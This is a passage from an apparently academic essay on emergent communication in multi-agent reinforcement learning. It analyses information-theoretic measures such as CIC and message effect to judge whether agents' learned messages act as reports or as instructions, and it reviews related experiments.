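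The contrast weakens if the wires rarely cross. If they cross in 10% of rounds, a report still carries 1 bit about the treasure, but it also carries 0.53 bits about the button, since the two agree nine times in ten. A message from a speaker that names the button carries 1 bit about the button and 0.53 bits about the treasure. If the wires never cross, both speakers' messages carry 1 bit about each, and the game again matches states to acts one to one.

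A larger channel allows a message to be both a report and an instruction. With four symbols, a speaker that sees the lamp can use a different symbol for each combination of treasure and wiring. Each symbol then carries 1 bit about the treasure and 1 bit about the button, and the listener could rely on either. Switching the lamp while holding the symbol fixed would show which one the listener uses.

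### The same reasoning with digits

In the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, the listener has to name the sum of the speaker's digit and its own, so the right answer to the same message changes with the listener's digit. Successful runs with both training losses came close to a perfect code, ending with an average reward of 0.98.

If the code is perfect and all ten digits are equally common, the listener's digit leaves ten equally likely sums, and the message determines which one is the answer. Given the listener's digit, the message and the answer therefore share log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. This value stays the same if the speaker uses its spare symbols as synonyms.

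If the experimenter pools all the games, the figure is much lower. The sum ranges from 0 to 18, and 9 comes up in 10 of the 100 pairs of digits, while 0 and 18 come up in one each. The sum's entropy is 4.03 bits. Knowing the speaker's digit leaves ten equally likely sums, or 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so the message carries 4.03 − 3.32 = 0.71 bits about the answer. The figure is above 0 because a speaker's 9 rules out every sum below 9 and a 0 rules out every sum above 9. If the listener had to name only the last digit of the sum, the pooled figure would be exactly 0, as in the game with crossed wires.

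A speaker that sees both digits and names their sum would be sending an instruction. Twenty symbols are enough to cover the 19 possible sums.

| Information in the message (bits) | Speaker names its own digit | Speaker sees both digits and names the sum |
|---|---|---|
| About the speaker's digit | 3.32 | 0.71 |
| About the answer | 0.71 | 4.03 |
| About the answer, given the listener's digit | 3.32 | 3.32 |

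These figures again follow from the formula for a perfect code; Eccles and colleagues did not publish them. The bottom row is also the CIC with listener weighting, which is the same for both speakers. Estimating the pooled figure for the first speaker from 1,000 games would give about 0.76 instead of 0.71 because of small-sample bias, which is too small to hide the contrast.

In the actual task, the speaker never sees the listener's digit, so it can't name the sum, and the calculation would only confirm this. The task could distinguish a report from an instruction only if the speaker saw both digits and could choose between reporting a digit and naming the sum.

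### "Enter the left tunnel"

But the speaker in the digit task could still be giving an instruction, because "add 3 to your digit" produces the same messages and answers as "my digit is 3". Likewise, a speaker in the tunnel game could mean "enter the left tunnel" and leave the listener to find the correct button. That symbol carries 1 bit about the treasure and 0 bits about the button, just as a report would.

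The objection is correct, and the figures depend on how the experimenter codes the listener's acts. If the acts are coded as button presses, the measures separate reports from orders to press a particular button. If they are coded as tunnel choices, "the treasure is on the left" and "enter the left tunnel" both share 1 bit with the treasure's location and 1 bit with the act. Locations and acts then match one to one again, and the measures don't separate the two messages. This matters because people usually give orders of the looser kind, such as "get some milk", which leave the exact movements to the listener.

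Varying the listener's goal helps. Suppose that in half of the rounds the agents earn their reward if the listener opens the tunnel with the treasure, and in the other half if it opens the empty one. The goal changes independently of the wires and the treasure, and the listener always knows it. Three speakers, each with as much knowledge as its message requires, can all achieve a perfect score:

| What the speaker's A means | Information about the treasure (bits) | Information about the tunnel opened (bits) | Information about the button pressed (bits) |
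|---|---|---|---|
| "The treasure is on the left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Open the left tunnel" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Press button 1" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each message shares information only with the thing it names. The order to open a tunnel looked like a report when only the wires varied, but it now looks like an order.

The report could also be translated as the conditional order "open the left tunnel if you want the treasure, and the right one if you don't". This order has the same figures as the report in every column. If the experimenter also varied the task, for example by having the listener either open a tunnel or mark the treasure on a map, the order would only need another clause. Whether a message counts as a report or an order therefore always depends on what the experimenter varied. Here, "report" means a message that the listener uses differently as each of those things changes.

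The conditional order becomes implausible as it gains clauses, however. With ten things that can each be in one of two states, it would need up to 1,024 clauses, while the report would still be a single fact. This suggests a test that doesn't depend on wording, in which the experimenter trains the pair on three of the four combinations of goal and wiring, then tests the listener on the fourth, where it must avoid the treasure with crossed wires. A listener that had learned a separate response for each combination should do no better than chance. One that had learned what the symbol implies about the treasure, and how the goal and the wires work, would press the right button. Success would be good evidence that the listener used the symbol as a fact, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, since a network may have learned to identify the treasure's location and still combine goal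 and wiring badly in a new situation.

### Reports that a listener believes without acting on them

All these tests detect a message only through its effect on the listener's actions. A person who already planned to stay at home may believe a report that it is raining and act no differently. Suppose the tunnel listener has to sit out half of the rounds. CIC is 1 bit in the rounds it plays and 0 in the others, so it averages 0.5 bits even if the listener takes in every report. For a listener that never gets to play, every act-based measure is 0.

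Lowe and colleagues first say that communication requires the receiving agent to "update its belief or alter its behaviour", but their formal definition of positive listening covers only behavior. The taxonomy by Peters and colleagues defines positive listening more broadly, as active processing of a message, whether or not the agent uses the message to choose an action. An agent that considers a message and then rejects it is therefore also listening. Peters and colleagues concede that the measures they list don't test whether a receiver can do more than follow instructions.

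One of those measures, the message effect, covers more than the listener's next act. Bouchacourt and Baroni introduced it in 2019. It is built like CIC, but it compares what the listener does and says next with what it would have done and said after other messages. A listener that takes no action in a round but passes the news on to a third agent would have a positive message effect and a CIC of 0. If it stored the news without passing it on, it would score 0 on both.

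Peters (2025) objects in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* that CIC highlights "order-following behavior" but misses an agent's ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message. CIC does miss this ability, since a message that the listener rejects doesn't affect its actions. The objection about order-following fits IC better. In the game with crossed wires, CIC is the same for the listener that obeys and the one that works out which button to press, while IC is positive only for the one that obeys. Peters plans a new measure of listening but doesn't give one.

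The wider definition is hard to apply because a listener that weighs a message and rejects it may behave exactly like one that ignores the channel, differing only in what its network computes internally.

In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) built a listener whose internal workings are easier to inspect. They worried that feeding messages directly into the network that chooses actions gives the speaker too much control over the listener, that training losses based on CIC make this worse, and that messages would then become "merely commands". They wanted a listener that uses information in the same way whether it saw something itself or heard about it from a reliable speaker.

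Their game is close to the two-tunnel game. A path forks into two corridors, and a randomly chosen one contains a flag. The speaker sees the whole map, while the listener sees only one square in each direction and has time to explore only one corridor. Without communication, the listener succeeds about half the time.

The listener has three parts. The first compresses what the listener currently sees into a short code. The second combines this code with the message to form a belief, a stored set of numbers that the network uses to predict everything the listener will see in the rest of the game. The third chooses actions from the current view and the belief. The message can affect the actions only through the belief, and if no message arrives, the belief doesn't change. In the smaller of two navigation games, this listener did about as well as an ordinary one, but in a larger game it did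 much worse.

A decoder can turn the belief back into a picture, so the researchers could see what the listener expected after a given symbol. The pictures showed parts of one corridor or the other. Early in training, the picture for one symbol showed only the general look of the game, but later it showed the flag in the right-hand corridor. The researchers also plotted CIC as evidence that the listener acted on the messages.

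These pictures are better evidence of what a symbol does to a listener than any action-based score, but they don't show that the symbol is a report. The belief is a prediction of what the listener will see. A listener that obeys the order "go right" will see the right-hand corridor with the flag in it, so its prediction will look the same as that of a listener that has learned where the flag is. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky concede that the difference between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor" isn't important in their games. They expect that more complex games, such as Capture the Flag, will need both kinds of message.

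The method would become informative in a game where the listener's goal varied. If the listener had to avoid the flag in some rounds, the experimenter could check whether its belief still placed the flag in the corridor it was avoiding. Training such a belief might be difficult, because it is trained only on what the listener later sees, and a listener that avoids the flag never sees it. The listener would have to learn what the symbols mean in the rounds when it looks for the flag and apply that in the others.

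The loss they designed for the speaker also favors reports, though they don't present it that way. It rewards messages that vary and that let a decoder reconstruct what the speaker saw. In the game with crossed wires, a speaker that sees both the treasure and the lamp has two facts to convey, each coded as 0 or 1. If it reports the treasure, the decoder gets that fact right and guesses 0.5 for the other, for an average squared error of 0.125. If it names the button, the decoder can recover neither fact, and the error is 0.25. Reporting the lamp would score as well as reporting the treasure, even though it is useless to the listener, which can already see the lamp.

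Researchers can also look for beliefs in ordinary networks by training a probe to predict the treasure's position from the listener's activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the listener uses the message, though. The message is one of the listener's inputs, so the early layers may encode the position even if the later layers never use it.

A cleaner test of a belief gives the listener a later chance to act on it. Suppose the treasure stays put for two rounds. The listener hears the symbol in the first round but cannot press a button until the second, when the wires have been reset at random and no new symbol arrives. If it remembers a report, it finds the treasure every time. If it remembers only "press button 1", it finds the treasure half the time, because that instruction was right for the old wiring. It could do better by also remembering the old wiring and working out where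 the treasure must have been, but then it would be treating the instruction as evidence about the treasure. The two codes therefore earn different rewards, and agents trained on this game would have a reason to prefer reports.

### What experiments have varied

No published reinforcement learning experiment seems to have varied the listener's goal, controls or knowledge to find out whether a learned message is a report or an instruction. This conclusion is tentative because the literature is large and such a test could appear in a paper about something else. Several experiments come close to such a test.

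In many systems, the designer decides what a message contains. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists as possible contents observations, actions, rewards, beliefs, objectives, earlier messages, and an agent's imagined future behavior or intentions. These all describe the sender or what it knows. The list doesn't explicitly include orders to the receiver.

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) compares two of these contents. Its agents have to find paths without getting in each other's way, and they revise their intended moves over several rounds of messages. A standard message contains learned features and the sender's current intention. When the agents revised their intentions but kept broadcasting the first one, performance fell to about the level of agents that sent no intentions. Success also dropped when the experimenters shuffled complete messages among the agents.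 The agents evidently benefit from up-to-date announcements that match their senders. But the announcements concern the sender's own move, and the designers built them into the messages, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would choose to tell each other, or whether they would give orders.

In other experiments the goal varies, but only the speaker knows it. The speaker in *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) receives a command in English, such as to push a red circle, and passes it on in its own symbols. The listener sees the grid but knows nothing about the task. As in Bogin and colleagues' grid world, the message could be a report or an order, and the listener has no goal of its own that could make the two differ.

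The test can also be inconclusive when a code describes the world from the listener's point of view. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021), one agent knows where the goal is and helps another navigate to it. When the agents had three symbols, one came to mean that the goal was behind the navigator and out of sight, another that it was close in front, and the third that it was farther ahead. A classifier that related the symbols to these regions was about 89% accurate. The paper describes the symbols as information about the goal's location. But "it is behind you" and "turn around" are nearly always right at the same moments, so decoding the symbols this way doesn't show whether they are reports or instructions.

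Correlations with both states and acts also leave open whether a message is a report or an instruction. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (2023), agents run the traffic lights of a road network. The researchers mapped the learned messages and colored the map first by the sender's inputs and then by its actions. Both colorings matched the messages, so the researchers concluded that the agents conveyed their observations and their intentions. But an agent's inputs largely determine its actions, so a message that tracked only one of the two would match both. Lowe and colleagues found that shared layers can produce such a match even when no agent uses the messages.

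*Mastering emergent language* (2019) goes further by using the agents' code to steer an agent. An agent called the Guide sends symbols that help another, the Learner, to navigate and carry out tasks. The symbols went with particular actions and with salient features of the environment, and CIC showed that the Learners gradually came to depend less on the channel. The researchers then described preset routes in the Guide's symbols for an agent to follow. An agent steered this way behaves as if it takes orders, but it would follow the same route if each symbol reported the direction of its next target. Sending the same symbols to agents with different targets would have been a better test.

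A different approach takes away the speaker's reason to give orders. In a game from *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one agent sees where a reward is buried on a 4 × 4 grid but can't move. It never earns anything, so ordinary training gives it no incentive to say anything useful. Its partner can't see the reward, earns 1 for digging in the right place and loses 0.01 for every other action. The researchers trained the messages without using reward, and the partner then did significantly better than agents with no channel or with messages trained the ordinary way.

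This speaker earns the same whatever its partner does, so it has no incentive to make its partner do anything in particular, and its messages can't be instructions. If the messages help the partner, they do so by carrying information about where the reward is. The partner might still treat a message as an order to dig in a certain square, but not as an order to make a particular move, because the same square may be above it at one step and to its left at another. As with the buttons and tunnels, the result depends on whether acts are defined as moves or destinations.

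Letting the speaker see both digits would be enough to turn the digit task into a direct test of which code agents choose when both are available. The speaker could name its own digit, as before, or add the two digits and name the sum, and either code would earn the full reward. The experimenter would measure how much information the messages share with the speaker's digit and with the answer. These values would be 3.32 and 0.71 bits if the speaker always named its digit, and 0.71 and 4.03 bits if it always named the sum. The result could also fall in between, for example if the speaker named the sum for small digits and its own digit for large ones.
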